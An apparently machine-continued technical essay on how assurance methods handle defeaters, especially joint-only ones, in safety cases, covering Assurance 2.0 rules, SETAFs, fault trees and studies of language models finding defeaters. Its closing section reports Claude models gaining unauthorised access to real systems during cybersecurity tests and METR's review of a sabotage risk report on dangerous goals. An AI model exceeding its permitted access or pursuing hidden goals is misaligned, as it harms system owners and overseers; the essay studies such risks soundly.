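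A safety case can combine an attack graph with a calculation done outside it. Instead of 38,760 joint attacks, the reviewer can add one node, "the total doubt exceeds 5%", which attacks the claim that the case is good enough. A separate program adds up the doubts and determines whether the node belongs in the graph. It has to repeat the calculation whenever someone refutes a doubt or changes an estimate, because the labelling rules do not update the total.

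## How assurance methods compute the effect of a defeater

Assurance 2.0, the method that adds up doubts, also has rules for determining which claims a defeater affects. Bloomfield and colleagues published these rules in 2024 for Clarissa/ASCE, a program for drawing and checking Assurance 2.0 cases. The rules serve much the same purpose as a labelling. In the rain example, however, C is never accepted under them once the objection is in the case, even after the operator has shown that the vehicle will stay off the road on wet nights.

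### The rules of Assurance 2.0

Each claim is true, false or unsupported. A claim is unsupported if its argument is incomplete or if an open defeater challenges it. The program starts at the bottom of the argument and works upwards:

- An assumption is true, provided that the author has marked it as an assumption and justified it.
- A claim with nothing beneath it is unsupported.
- A claim that only reports a measurement, such as "the log records a miss rate of 5%", is true if the log is there and unsupported if it is missing.

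The next claim up states what the measurement means, for example that the detector meets its target on the verification images. Here a person has to judge the evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest asking how much likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false, and one measure they give is the logarithm of that ratio:

log [P(evidence | claim) / P(evidence | not claim)]

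A strongly positive result makes the claim true, a result near zero leaves it unsupported, and a strongly negative result makes it false. A log that would look the same whether or not the detector met its target scores zero, even if the engineers kept it carefully. Reviewers can apply the idea without numbers.

Most of the remaining steps are conjunctive, meaning the parent claim is true if all the subclaims and the sideclaim are true. The sideclaim is an extra claim that justifies the step, for instance by stating that the subclaims cover every case. In a disjunctive decomposition, the parent is true if the sideclaim and at least one subclaim are true. If either kind of step doesn't meet its condition, the parent is unsupported, not false.

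Bloomfield and colleagues exclude this because it would commit the fallacy of denying the antecedent, which infers "if not P, then not Q" from "if P, then Q". Suppose we argue that the detector meets its target on the road because it passed the image test and the images represent the road. If the detector failed the test only because some image files were corrupted, it may still meet the target.

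Defeaters come in two types. An ordinary defeater can point at any node, including evidence and inference steps. If the node is a claim, the defeater affects that claim; otherwise it affects the claim directly above. The program ignores the defeater if it is false. If it is true or unsupported, the affected claim becomes unsupported, whatever other support it has. An uninvestigated doubt therefore has the same effect as a proven one. A true ordinary defeater does not make its target false, because it may only call the target into question. This suits undercutting defeaters such as A and B.

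An exact defeater is the negation of the claim or defeater it points at, so its target has the opposite truth value. If the defeater is unsupported, so is its target. The author has to mark a defeater as exact in the program, because the program does not interpret the wording of claims.

This difference affects even the simplest reply. In the earlier example, the build records answered the objection that the test log came from an older version of the detector, and the attack graph reinstated the claim. If the reviewer enters this reply as an ordinary defeater, the objection becomes unsupported but still blocks the claim. The reply has to be an exact defeater, "the test log does not come from an older version", with the build records as its evidence. Bloomfield and colleagues describe second-level defeaters in general as a way to refute first-level ones, but under their summary of the rules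 only exact defeaters can do so.

### The rain example

To enter the rain objection, a reviewer can attach an ordinary defeater to C:

- W: the test set has no images of rain at night, and the vehicle will drive in rain at night.

W rests on A and B through a conjunctive decomposition. Suppose the argument for C is complete and would make C true if nobody had challenged it. A and B can each be true, false or unsupported, which gives nine combinations.

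When A and B are both true, W is true and C is unsupported, as it should be. In the other eight combinations, at least one of A and B is not true, so W is unsupported. An unsupported defeater also makes its target unsupported, so C is unsupported in all nine combinations. Bloomfield and colleagues do not discuss such an example, but the result follows from their published rules.

The SETAF labels C as in for the five of the nine combinations where A or B is out. Suppose the operator proves that the vehicle will never go out on a wet night, and the reviewer accepts that B is false. The decomposition beneath W does not carry this change up to W, so W stays unsupported and C stays blocked. Collecting the missing images would make A false too, but would not change either result.

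The caution makes sense if W is vague. If the reviewer had written "the tests leave out conditions that the vehicle will meet", A and B would be one way for W to be true, and snow would be another. Refuting B would then answer the point about rain but not the one about snow. With the narrow wording, W is the conjunction of A and B, so if B is false, W is false. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that falsity could properly pass upwards when the subclaims are equivalent to the parent. The program does not do this because it cannot distinguish the vague wording from the narrow one.

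### Releasing the claim

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend an exact defeater for such cases. Here it has to be the negation of W:

- X: the test set has images of rain at night, or the vehicle will not drive in rain at night.

When the reviewer attaches X to W, the program ignores A and B beneath W and gives W the opposite value to X. The author then has to establish only one half of X. If the plan is to keep the vehicle off wet roads, the subclaim beneath X is "the vehicle will not drive in rain at night". Its main support is E, which states that the permitted operating conditions exclude rain. Because every step should be deductive, the author also needs a sideclaim that the vehicle stays within those conditions, even if rain starts mid-journey. If all this holds, X is true, W is false and C is true again.

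The author could also put both halves beneath X in a disjunctive decomposition, which would cover every combination. Bloomfield and colleagues discourage disjunction in arguments meant to establish a claim, except in templates that different projects will complete in different ways. In their example, a newly installed light bulb has a long life either because it is an LED or because its label promises 10,000 hours. Most authors will know which half of X they intend to prove and can leave out the other.

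It would be a mistake to attach an exact defeater to C itself, because that would turn the undercut into a rebuttal.

Bloomfield and colleagues also express the rules as a logic program. The program distinguishes two kinds of negation. Strict negation requires a proof that a statement is false, while weak negation requires only that nobody has proved it true. For the rain example, the published translation gives two rules:

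1. C, if the support for C holds and W is strictly false.
2. W, if A and B.

Neither rule can prove that W is false, so C never follows, which reproduces the result for all nine combinations. Two more rules fix this:

3. W is strictly false if A is strictly false.
4. W is strictly false if B is strictly false.

With all four rules, C follows whenever somebody has refuted A or B. The extra rules are correct only for the narrow wording of W, and a person has to make that judgement.

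Changing the negation in rule 1 from strict to weak would also let C hold, but too easily. C would then hold unless somebody had proved both A and B, so an unexamined doubt would not count against it. The table compares the options with the SETAF.

| A and B | Combinations | SETAF | Rules 1 and 2 | Exact defeater X, or rules 1 to 4 | Weak negation in rule 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 1 | out | unsupported | unsupported | unsupported |
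| Neither refuted, at least one unsupported | 3 | undecided | unsupported | unsupported | true |
| At least one refuted | 5 | in | unsupported | true | true |

The exact defeater gives the same conditions for accepting C as the SETAF, but it does not distinguish "out" from "undecided". A reviewer who wants to know why C is unsupported therefore has to look at the values of A and B.

When Bloomfield and colleagues published the rules, Clarissa/ASCE did not yet calculate the value "false". A user could mark a defeater as addressed, and the program then treated the defeater and everything beneath it as a comment. Marking W as addressed releases C, but it also disconnects C from B. If the operator adds wet nights to the timetable a year later, the program will not reopen the objection. With X in place, withdrawing the timetable evidence leaves both X and C unsupported.

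### Eliminative argumentation

Some engineers use exact defeaters for the main argument too. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed eliminative argumentation from an idea of Francis Bacon's. Engineers using it start from the claim that the system is unsafe and try to refute every reason why it might be. If they succeed, the system is not unsafe, which in classical logic means it is safe. In Assurance 2.0, the author attaches the exact defeater "the system is unsafe" to the top claim and tries to refute it.

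Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with an electric light. The exact defeater is the claim that the light is not OK, and its disjunctive decomposition lists what might be wrong with the light. Refuting every item should refute the defeater and so establish that the light is OK.

Under the rules as written, a disjunctive decomposition makes its parent true or leaves it unsupported, so even when every item is false, "the light is not OK" is only unsupported, and so is the top claim. The difficulty, as with W, is that the light might fail for a reason that is not on the list, such as a power cut. If a sideclaim establishes that the list is complete, the parent should be false when every item is false, but this needs an additional rule. The nine-case result can therefore arise wherever a refutation has to pass through a decomposition, not only with joint-only defeaters.

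Engineers have nonetheless used eliminative argumentation on real systems. Bloomfield and colleagues cite, for example, a 2023 study of the machine protection system for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. That study predates the rules, so its success does not test them.

Goodenough and colleagues suggested measuring confidence by counting resolved defeaters. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains the notation, in which x|y means that the author has resolved x of the y defeaters in the argument. Joint-only defeaters make this count hard to interpret. If the reviewer lists A and B as two defeaters, refuting B gives 1|2, which makes the attack look only half resolved. If the reviewer lists the pair as one defeater, the same refutation gives 1|1. The article also notes that nobody has defined how much each resolved defeater should raise confidence. *Assurance 2.0*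 (2020), the manifesto that introduced the method, proposed that confidence should depend on the severity of the defeaters as well as the number resolved.

Other methods let a defeater's effect vary in degree. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes qualitative defeaters as binary because they either refute their target or leave it unchanged, though this doesn't quite fit Assurance 2.0, where an ordinary defeater removes support without refuting anything. In *Certus* (2025), a language for calculating confidence, a defeater lowers confidence in its target according to the defeater's credibility. Users write their own expressions for combining confidence, so the program first checks that these obey twelve rules about defeaters. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) goes beyond the sum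 of doubts with a method that treats subclaims differently according to how much they depend on one another. Graded effects are useful when B is only probable, but someone still has to specify that A and B matter only together.

### Notation and exchange formats

With the most widely known way of drawing defeaters, people have to work out the effects themselves. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) has a "dialectic extension" that adds a dashed arrow for a challenge and a cross for anything that a challenge has defeated. The arrow runs from one claim or one item of evidence to any element or relationship in the diagram, including another challenge. Because each challenge has a single source, the rain objection again needs a node like W, with A and B as its supporting claims and a dashed arrow to C.

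In SCSC's sample process, a challenge defeats its target as soon as somebody draws it, and a successful counter-challenge removes the cross. How far a defeat spreads beyond its immediate target is a matter for expert judgement, and SCSC gives two examples with different outcomes:

- A challenge defeats the reasoning that connects a claim to its two subclaims. The experts still consider the claim true, so it gets no cross, but it now lacks support and somebody has to repair the argument.
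- A challenge defeats one of three subclaims. The experts decide that the other two are enough and that the parent claim is weaker but still valid. This might happen when the three subclaims concern the product, the process that produced it and its record in the field.

In the second example, Assurance 2.0 would make the parent unsupported, because a conjunctive step needs every subclaim. The experts' answer is more informative if the three subclaims are separate lines of support. It is also harder to check, because the lines in the diagram look the same whether the claim needs all three subclaims or two would be enough. SCSC therefore suggests recording the reasons for each such decision.

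Bloomfield and colleagues object that GSN has no value between true and refuted. That is true of its symbols, although SCSC's first example describes a claim that is undefeated and unsupported. For the rain objection, an expert who knows that B is false will correctly cross out W and clear C. But a program cannot repeat that judgement when the timetable changes, and in a case with two hundred defeaters someone will eventually forget to repeat it by hand.

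A joint attack fits more naturally into the *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2026), or SACM, a format for exchanging assurance cases between tools from the standards organisation OMG (Object Management Group). In the current formal version, 2.3 from October 2023, every relationship between parts of an argument has one or more sources, exactly one target, and a flag that turns it into a counter-relation. An attack in a SETAF has the same form, so A and B can be the two sources of one counter-relation against C, with no need for W.

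Wheeler, in *ArgumentReasoning Connection to AssertedInference is Underspecified in SACM v2.3*, describes how this is drawn, with a plain line from each source to a dot and an arrow from the dot to the target. He complains that the specification does not make clear how to attach a written explanation to the dot. This gap is inconvenient for a joint-only defeater, because the explanation of why A and B matter together belongs there. OMG's definition also does not state what happens to the target when one source fails, although calling the sources premises suggests that the inference needs all of them. A tool would have to add the labelling rule.

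A proposed revision would remove this option for inferences. In a marked-up copy of the 2.3 text, each inference has exactly one source, which must be undefeated for the conclusion to be undefeated. In an issue listed in OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel Avatar* (2026), Robert Martin of MITRE had asked for tighter definitions because version 2.3 left some sources and targets undefined or restricted them only in side conditions. OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel 2.4 RTF Agenda* (2026) also included simplifying the model among its goals. These aims are reasonable, but a limit of one source would force reviewers to combine A and B into a compound claim before attacking C. OMG published a beta of version 2.4 in September 2026 for information only, and 2.3 is still the version to follow for compliance. Toolmakers who rely on several sources should check the final text of 2.4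 before they switch.

### Joint attacks in published tools

Alcântara and colleagues translate between SETAFs and normal logic programs, so a safety case written as a logic program is close to a SETAF. In *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) built an export from the ASCE tool to s(CASP), a logic programming system. Their main example is the assurance case for ArduCopter, open-source drone software. The exported program differs from a normal logic program because it uses strict negation, under which a claim with a defeater holds only if the defeater is strictly false.

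The user asks s(CASP) whether the top claim follows. If it does not, the user queries its negation and gets an explanation that lists the unresolved defeaters. In the rain example, this list would be useful only if refuting B removed W from it, which requires rules 3 and 4.

Murugesan and colleagues also let users forbid combinations of statements. One of their checks covers reusable argument templates that may each be flawless but conflict when used in the same case. For ArduCopter, they wrote a rule against combining a template for testing at one level of rigour with a template for code coverage at another. Such a rule represents a joint conflict but not a joint attack, because it does not specify which statement must be rejected. In the rain example, a rule that A, B and C cannot all hold would report a violation, but a person would have to work out that C is the statement to reject.

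Security researchers have combined joint attacks with argumentation more directly. *Argumentation-based Semantics for Attack-Defense Networks*, by Gabbay, Horne and colleagues, starts from diagrams of how intruders might reach a company's data and how the company might stop them, including through joint attacks and joint defences. As with the image test and the track trials, an attacker has to defeat every independent defence, but if a defence consists of measures that work only together, the attacker needs to defeat only one of them.

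Gabbay and colleagues warn that in logical and legal argument, defeating every known support for a claim does not make the claim false, because a new support may turn up. This matches the rule about denying the antecedent. They also want features that a SETAF lacks. A strong password can withstand a dictionary attack without eliminating the attacker, bribing a guard weakens the protection without removing it, and attacks cost money. Some of this would be useful for safety, where a speed limit may reduce the harm from a missed pedestrian without improving the detector. But their networks represent opponents choosing weapons, and two incompatible weapons may both be worth having, whereas the claims in a safety case have to be true together.

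### Whether safety cases need defeasible semantics

Theories of defeasible reasoning, such as Dung's, allow conclusions while objections remain unresolved. Bloomfield and colleagues reject this for Assurance 2.0, as Rushby did in 2015, and add that defeaters are transient, active only while developers build a case or reviewers explore it. By the end, someone has refuted each defeater, changed the case or the system to address it, or accepted it as a residual doubt and given reasons. Until then, the program only has to show which parts of the case are unresolved, and a defeater's content hardly matters for that purpose.

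This explains why an uninvestigated doubt counts as much as a proven one. If a reviewer suspects that something is wrong with C, the developer should find out what it is, and letting C stand in the meantime would remove the incentive to do so. The SETAF is less strict about replies, but no more lenient about open doubts if the reviewer marks them as undecided.

Bloomfield and colleagues are equally strict about alternative arguments. When a safety case offers two arguments for one claim, they require both. An author might offer two so that assessors who dislike one can rely on the other. If either were enough, the author could complete one and abandon the other, which would defeat this purpose. Under this rule, the outdated log alone leaves the 7% target unsupported, even if the track trials are sound. The joint-only defeater {d₁, d₂}, made up of one fault in each line of evidence, becomes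 two separate defeaters.

They treat redundant hardware similarly. Suppose a system has two subsystems and is safe as long as either works. An argument that considered only the first subsystem would be inadequate, because nobody knows in advance which one will fail, and two working subsystems might interfere with each other. The author has to cover three situations: both work, only the first works, and only the second works. This is convincing for hardware, because the system will actually encounter all three situations, but less convincing for evidence. If the log turns out to be outdated, the track trials are as sound as before, so the claim still has one good argument, though not the two the author promised. A reviewer needs to know both facts, but marking the claim "unsupported" shows only that one of the promised arguments has failed.

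The main objection to treating defeaters as transient is that people have to make decisions before every doubt is closed. A regulator receives the case as it stands on a certain date. A developer with fifty open defeaters and a limited budget has to choose which to investigate. New doubts also arise after the system is deployed. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to part of an argument that an AI model cannot give much help to cyberattackers. With only seven components in the argument, they needed 99.3% confidence in each to reach 95% overall. They expect such confidence to be very hard to achieve and propose ranking open defeaters by how likely each is to be sustained, how much effort it would take to resolve, and how much it affects the logic of the case and confidence in the top claim.

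Ranking questions requires knowing what would follow from each answer, and the nine-case result has a weakness here. Under rules 1 and 2, C stays unsupported whether a developer refutes A, refutes B or does nothing, so the developer cannot see that an afternoon spent checking the operator's timetable might settle the matter. In the SETAF, refuting either A or B is enough to restore support for C. Bloomfield and colleagues allow approximate assessments of open cases to estimate progress and direct attention, so this kind of analysis is compatible with their method.

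Their strictness is right for the final decision. As long as neither A nor B has been refuted, nobody should rely on C under either the SETAF or Assurance 2.0. The two give different results only once somebody has answered the objection, and then the SETAF is correct. Exact defeaters remove this difference and keep the rule that open doubts block the case. It is sensible to compute the consequences of defeaters during the work and to allow approval only when no open defeater remains. Accepted residual doubts need a separate record. The program counts them as false, so a claim's value does not show whether somebody refuted an objection or decided to tolerate it.

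Patrick Graydon raised a more general doubt about all such calculations in *Formal Assurance Arguments: A Solution in Search of a Problem?* (2015). He surveyed proposals to formalise assurance arguments and questioned whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. One of his concerns was that only people who can read formal logic would be able to read the arguments. This would be a serious problem in the rain example, because the person most likely to know that B is false is the route planner, who may not read formal logic.

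A SETAF requires less formalization than the proposals that translate every claim into logic. A and B stay in ordinary English, and the reviewer adds only that they attack C together. Murugesan and colleagues also formalize statements partly, recording only the object, property and environment that each one concerns. They report positive feedback from people who write and evaluate assurance cases, but this does not show that those people catch more mistakes. Similarly, the derivations above show what the rules imply, but not whether reviewers who use them judge safety cases better. Graydon called for experiments to settle the question. A suitable experiment would give two groups of reviewers the same safety case, with several joint-only defeaters and replies to some of them, and let only one group use the computed labels. It would then compare how often each group correctly identified the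 claims that still stood.

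## Finding defeaters that combine

An experiment like that would test reviewers on combinations the experimenters had planted. In a real review, somebody has to notice that A and B combine before any labelling rule can use them.

Checking every combination is rarely practical. Forty candidate defeaters make 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs and 40 × 39 × 38 / 6 = 9,880 triples. At five minutes each, the pairs would take 65 hours and the triples another 823. Real cases can be larger. Khakzad Shahandashti (2024), in *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters*, counts 105 potential defeaters in the published case for the Large Hadron Collider's machine protection system. Those make 5,460 pairs and 187,460 triples.

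Some of these combinations need no checking. A defeater that defeats a claim alone cannot be part of a joint-only defeater of that claim. So if 25 of the 40 each defeat the claim alone, the reviewer only needs to check combinations of the other 15, which make 105 pairs and 455 triples. Each joint-only pair the reviewer finds then rules out the 13 triples that contain it, because a triple fails the subset test if two of its members are enough to defeat the claim.

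But the list of candidates may also be too short. Few people would think to write down B, the statement that the vehicle will drive in rain at night, as a doubt, because it is an ordinary fact about the service. A reviewer who only combines doubts with each other will therefore miss the rain objection. Pairing the 40 doubts with, say, 200 statements about the vehicle's design and use would add 8,000 pairs, so the reviewer needs some idea of where to look.

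### Where to look first

Claims with more support than they need are a good place to start looking for defeaters that combine, since a set of faults, one in each line of support, can defeat such a claim.

Reviewers can also find defeaters that combine by examining the assumptions behind inference steps. C, the claim that the measured miss rate holds on the road, assumes that for each kind of weather, either the test set covers it or the vehicle never meets it. This assumption fails if the test set lacks some kind of weather and the vehicle meets that same kind. Any assumption of the form "P or Q" gives a joint-only pair like this, because it fails only when P and Q are both false. With a list of 12 kinds of weather, the reviewer has 12 pairs to check. Combining every gap in the tests with every kind of weather on the road would give up to 144 pairs, most of them pointless, such as missing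 images of snow and a vehicle that drives in fog.

Asking which assumptions several lines of support share also helps, because what looks like a pair of defeaters may be a single defeater of a shared assumption. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone whose safety argument assumed that combining several sensors gave redundancy, but when the sensors were badly calibrated, combining them amplified correlated errors.

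The engineers may already have done this search for physical failures. Fault-tree analysis starts from an unwanted event and works down through its possible causes, marking whether any one cause is enough or all of them must occur. A minimal cut set is a set of basic failures that together produce the event, where every failure in the set is needed. A minimal cut set with two or more members is therefore a joint-only defeater of the claim that the event will not happen.

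Suppose a vehicle brakes when either its camera system or its radar reports a pedestrian. The unwanted event is that it does not brake for a pedestrian in its path, and there are five basic failures:

- b: the brakes fail.
- p: the power supply that both sensors share fails.
- d: dirt blocks the camera lens.
- m: the detector misses the pedestrian in a clear image.
- r: a knock has put the radar out of alignment.

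The camera system fails if d, m or p occurs, and the radar fails if r or p occurs. With "+" for "or" and letters side by side for "and", the event is:

b + (d + m + p)(r + p)

Multiplying out gives b + dr + dp + mr + mp + pr + p. Since p is enough alone, every longer term that contains it is redundant, which leaves:

b + p + dr + mr

Five failures make ten pairs and ten triples, but the reviewer has to enter only two joint attacks, {d, r} and {m, r}, and the single attacks by b and p. If the engineers had wrongly drawn a separate power supply for each sensor, the same calculation would have given six pairs, including one in which both supplies fail. It would not have shown that a failure of the shared supply is enough on its own.

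Before entering {d, r}, someone still has to check that both failures can be present on the same journey without a warning. The tree also covers only failures of the vehicle. Gohar points out that fault-tree analysis is used to find events that lead to a hazard, while defeaters target weaknesses in the argument. A gap in the test images would not normally appear in the tree. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, note that some published defeaters are really failure conditions, such as a loss of power, and ask whether searching for defeaters is meant to add to safety analysis or replace it. For joint-only defeaters, the search should add to safety analysis, since a fault tree lists combinations of failures more reliably than a brainstorm does.

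### What searches have found

Checklists can also prompt reviewers. Gohar's search for papers published between 2004 and 2024 yielded only six safety arguments, from ten papers, for the taxonomy, partly because many published cases do not mention defeaters. The seven categories are logical fallacies, operating context, validity of evidence, requirements, structure, adversaries and uncertainty. Two researchers classified the defeaters individually, and no category is for combinations of defeaters.

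Even so, some entries combine conditions. Gohar's example of missing redundancy is that an electrical short damages a drone's transmitter "and there is no backup transmitter". Neither condition alone would stop the ground station from controlling the drone, so this is a joint-only pair recorded as one defeater. Another entry is that the wind changes and the pilot does not detect it. A reviewer could find pairs like these in an existing list by looking for the word "and". Gohar tried the taxonomy on one new drone case and left user studies for later, so nobody yet knows how many more defeaters people find with it.

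Language models could make it possible to search widely with little effort, but the published studies have mostly tested them on single defeaters. Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 15 questions about the rules of eliminative argumentation and seven requests for invented examples. Two researchers rated its answers 1.40 on average, on a scale from 1 (correct) to 5 (incorrect). The test did not include finding flaws in a real safety case. Only three of the seven requests were for a defeater, one each against an invented claim, inference rule and piece of evidence.

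Khakzad Shahandashti's thesis went on to try real material, nine fragments from the collider case and an air traffic control case, with 20 known defeaters between them. The prompt told GPT-4 Turbo to examine each element in turn and decide whether it could have a defeater, so the model was not looking for combinations. Two assessors rated the results from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable):

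| | No background on the system | Background on the system |
|---|---|---|
| No worked example | 4.72 | 4.00 |
| One worked example | 2.94 | 3.89 |

Similarity in wording to known defeaters is a poor guide to a defeater's quality. The prompt with neither an example nor background produced the least reasonable defeaters, but they scored highest on one measure of this similarity.

*CoDefeater* (2024) also compared a model's output with known defeaters, but used people to judge the matches. GPT-3.5, prompted with one claim at a time, fully matched more than half of the known defeaters in two cases (with 103 and 20 defeaters) and missed fewer than 15%. It had more trouble with implicit assumptions, which is discouraging because the rain objection depends on one. The study left combinations of claims to future work.

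Graydon and Lehman reviewed 14 works on language models and assurance arguments and concluded that the studies had not shown the models to be effective. One of their objections is that the published cases may have been in a model's training data. Scoring a model against known defeaters has a further drawback for joint-only defeaters, because the model gets no credit for finding a combination that the original authors missed.

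Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, reports a more practical test, in which eight practitioners used a model while developing assurance cases. They added about 32% of the model's defeaters to their cases. Around 30% of the defeaters in the study came only from the model and 23% only from the people. Three reviewers also assessed 171 generated defeaters individually, checking whether each stated what was wrong, where and why. About 52% were concrete on all three points, and about 5% were beyond repair.

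Even experts find it difficult to judge whether a defeater is good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, examined two reviewers' ratings of that set of defeaters, which GPT-4 had written for a cruise control system and the collider. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.024 to 0.442. It was lowest for the explanations of why the cruise control defeaters mattered, where the reviewers agreed on 42 out of 75.

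Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a classifier to rate defeaters. Its F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) averaged 0.84 when they compared it with the two reviewers together. It scored only 0.43 to 0.69 against each reviewer separately, so it does little to settle which ratings were right. It also rated each defeater individually, as the reviewers had. A joint-only defeater could get full marks if its author put A under "what" and B under "why", but the ratings would not show that the objection needed both.

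In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked newer models to review whole arguments in Goal Structuring Notation. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, wrote prompts from them, and tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash on cases from healthcare, cars and computing. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1, but the models sometimes invented problems or wrote comments too general to be useful. The reviews were scored for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, so a review could do well on all three without finding any joint-only defeaters.

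All of these models are old. Even Rohlinger and colleagues, who posted their paper in July 2026, used defeaters written by GPT-4. Today's models are much more capable, so these results are weak evidence about how well they would find combinations if asked.

The time needed to read the output may matter more than the computation needed for the search. Forty defeaters make 10,660 pairs and triples, and a model that wrongly flagged 2% of them would produce about 213 false alarms. Asking the model to apply the subset test to each suggestion, and to explain why removing any one member leaves the claim undefeated, should remove some of these false alarms and would make the remaining suggestions quicker to check.

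### Which defeater to resolve first

Once the search is over, the developer has to decide what to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues propose three steps:

1. Start with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, for example by challenging a reasoning step.
2. Next take those that would require the widest changes to the system or the argument if they turned out to be right.
3. Rank the rest by a score.

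The score is:

(w₁ × probability + w₂ × impact) / (w₃ × effort)

Probability is the chance that investigation will sustain the defeater, so that the developer has to change the system or the argument. Impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the developer refuted the defeater. Effort is the team's estimate of the work needed to resolve the defeater. Each team chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ according to how much it wants each quantity to count.

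Barrett and colleagues apply this to a claim that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. One defeater is that new attacks have gone undetected for weeks in the past. They give it a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6, so with all weights set to 1 it scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38. The other defeater is that managers under pressure have failed to follow shutdown procedures. It scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85, so the team should investigate the undetected attacks first. The numbers are hypothetical, and Barrett and colleagues warn that the weights can have a large effect, since the impacts here are much smaller than the probabilities.

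The scheme assumes that defeaters are independent. Barrett and colleagues recognise that a team should perhaps assess some defeaters as a group, but leave this to future work. The rain example shows why this matters. Suppose a team is 80% confident in the top claim when it sets aside four open doubts. Two concern evidence. Some verification images may also be in the training data, and the test log may come from an older version. Either problem would remove all support for the claim. The other two doubts are A, which is certain, and B, which has a probability of 0.6.

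Neither A nor B would force any change if the other were false. A team that considers them separately, each time supposing the other false, therefore gives each a 0 probability of being sustained and an impact of 0. As a pair, they have a 0.6 probability of being sustained, and refuting them would raise confidence from 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 to 0.8, an impact of 0.48. The only effort is checking B, because A is already settled.

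| Defeater | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.3 | 3.60 |
| Verification images in the training data | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 1.08 |
| Log from an older version | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| A alone | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| B alone | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

A and B rank last when scored separately but first when scored as a pair. The pair belongs in step 1, before the scoring step, because together A and B challenge the inference from the test to the road.

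The result depends on what the team enters as the probability. If it used the chance that each statement is true, A would score 1 / 0.1 = 10 and B would score 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. A would then rank first, although it is already settled and needs no investigation. The formula adds probability and impact, so a defeater can score highly with no impact. Multiplying them would avoid this, but would return both scores to zero.

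A simpler correction is to calculate each impact given what the team already knows. If A is known to be true, refuting B raises confidence by 0.48, so B gets the right score without a separate entry for the pair. This works only if someone has recorded that A and B attack C together. When both A and B are uncertain, the team still has to score them as a pair.

It also has to choose which member to check first. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the two members are true, e₁ and e₂ the effort of checking them, and suppose that they are independent. If the team starts with the first member, it needs to check the other only if the first is true, so the expected effort is e₁ + p₁e₂. Starting with the first member is better when:

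e₁ / (1 − p₁) < e₂ / (1 − p₂)

Barrett and colleagues generally advise doing the easier investigation first, but this can be wrong within a pair. Suppose that an undetected dirty lens has a probability of 0.7 and takes 0.2 units of effort to check, while an undetected misaligned radar has a probability of 0.2 and takes 0.3. Starting with the lens takes 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.41 units on average, and starting with the radar takes 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.34. The radar is also in both of the joint attacks from the fault tree, so showing that the vehicle always detects a misaligned radar would answer both, while solving the dirty lens problem would answer only one.

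## Safety claims about learned systems

Engineers can build a fault tree only if they know what each part does and how it can fail. They know much less about a learned system, because its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a specification. Nobody wrote the rule that a pedestrian detector uses to recognise a child, or specified what a large language model will do when it works as an agent, using software tools to carry out long tasks. A safety case for such a system must rely mostly on observations of its behaviour, and doubts about those observations often matter only in combination.

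### Samples of behaviour

A test samples a system's behaviour. If a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. So 3,000 trials without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A company that runs a model hundreds of millions of times may see failures that its tests had little chance of finding.

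The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use, which is not true in the rain example. More trials of the same kind do not help with this. The AI company Anthropic had this problem when it searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth. Reading the original 141,000 more carefully would not have uncovered it. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. This found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

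Evidence may also fail to carry over from one version of a model to the next. When the detector's test log came from an older version, engineers could use build records to determine whether the versions were identical. If two versions of ordinary software differ, engineers can usually read the changes and rerun the affected tests. But further training can change a model's behaviour in ways that nobody can identify by comparing the two versions.

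Anthropic relied on this kind of carry-over in February 2026, when it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Claude Opus 4.5 to be very unlikely to have dangerous goals of its own. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, disagreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. It thought the changes in scale and training were too large for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance about the newer one. It asked for empirical support, such as experiments in which similar changes had made little difference to the relevant behaviour.

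This objection is a joint-only defeater. One member is that the evidence comes from an earlier model, and the other is that training has since changed the behaviour in question. The first is true of almost every newly finished model. The experiments METR asked for would address the second.

### When a model recognises a test

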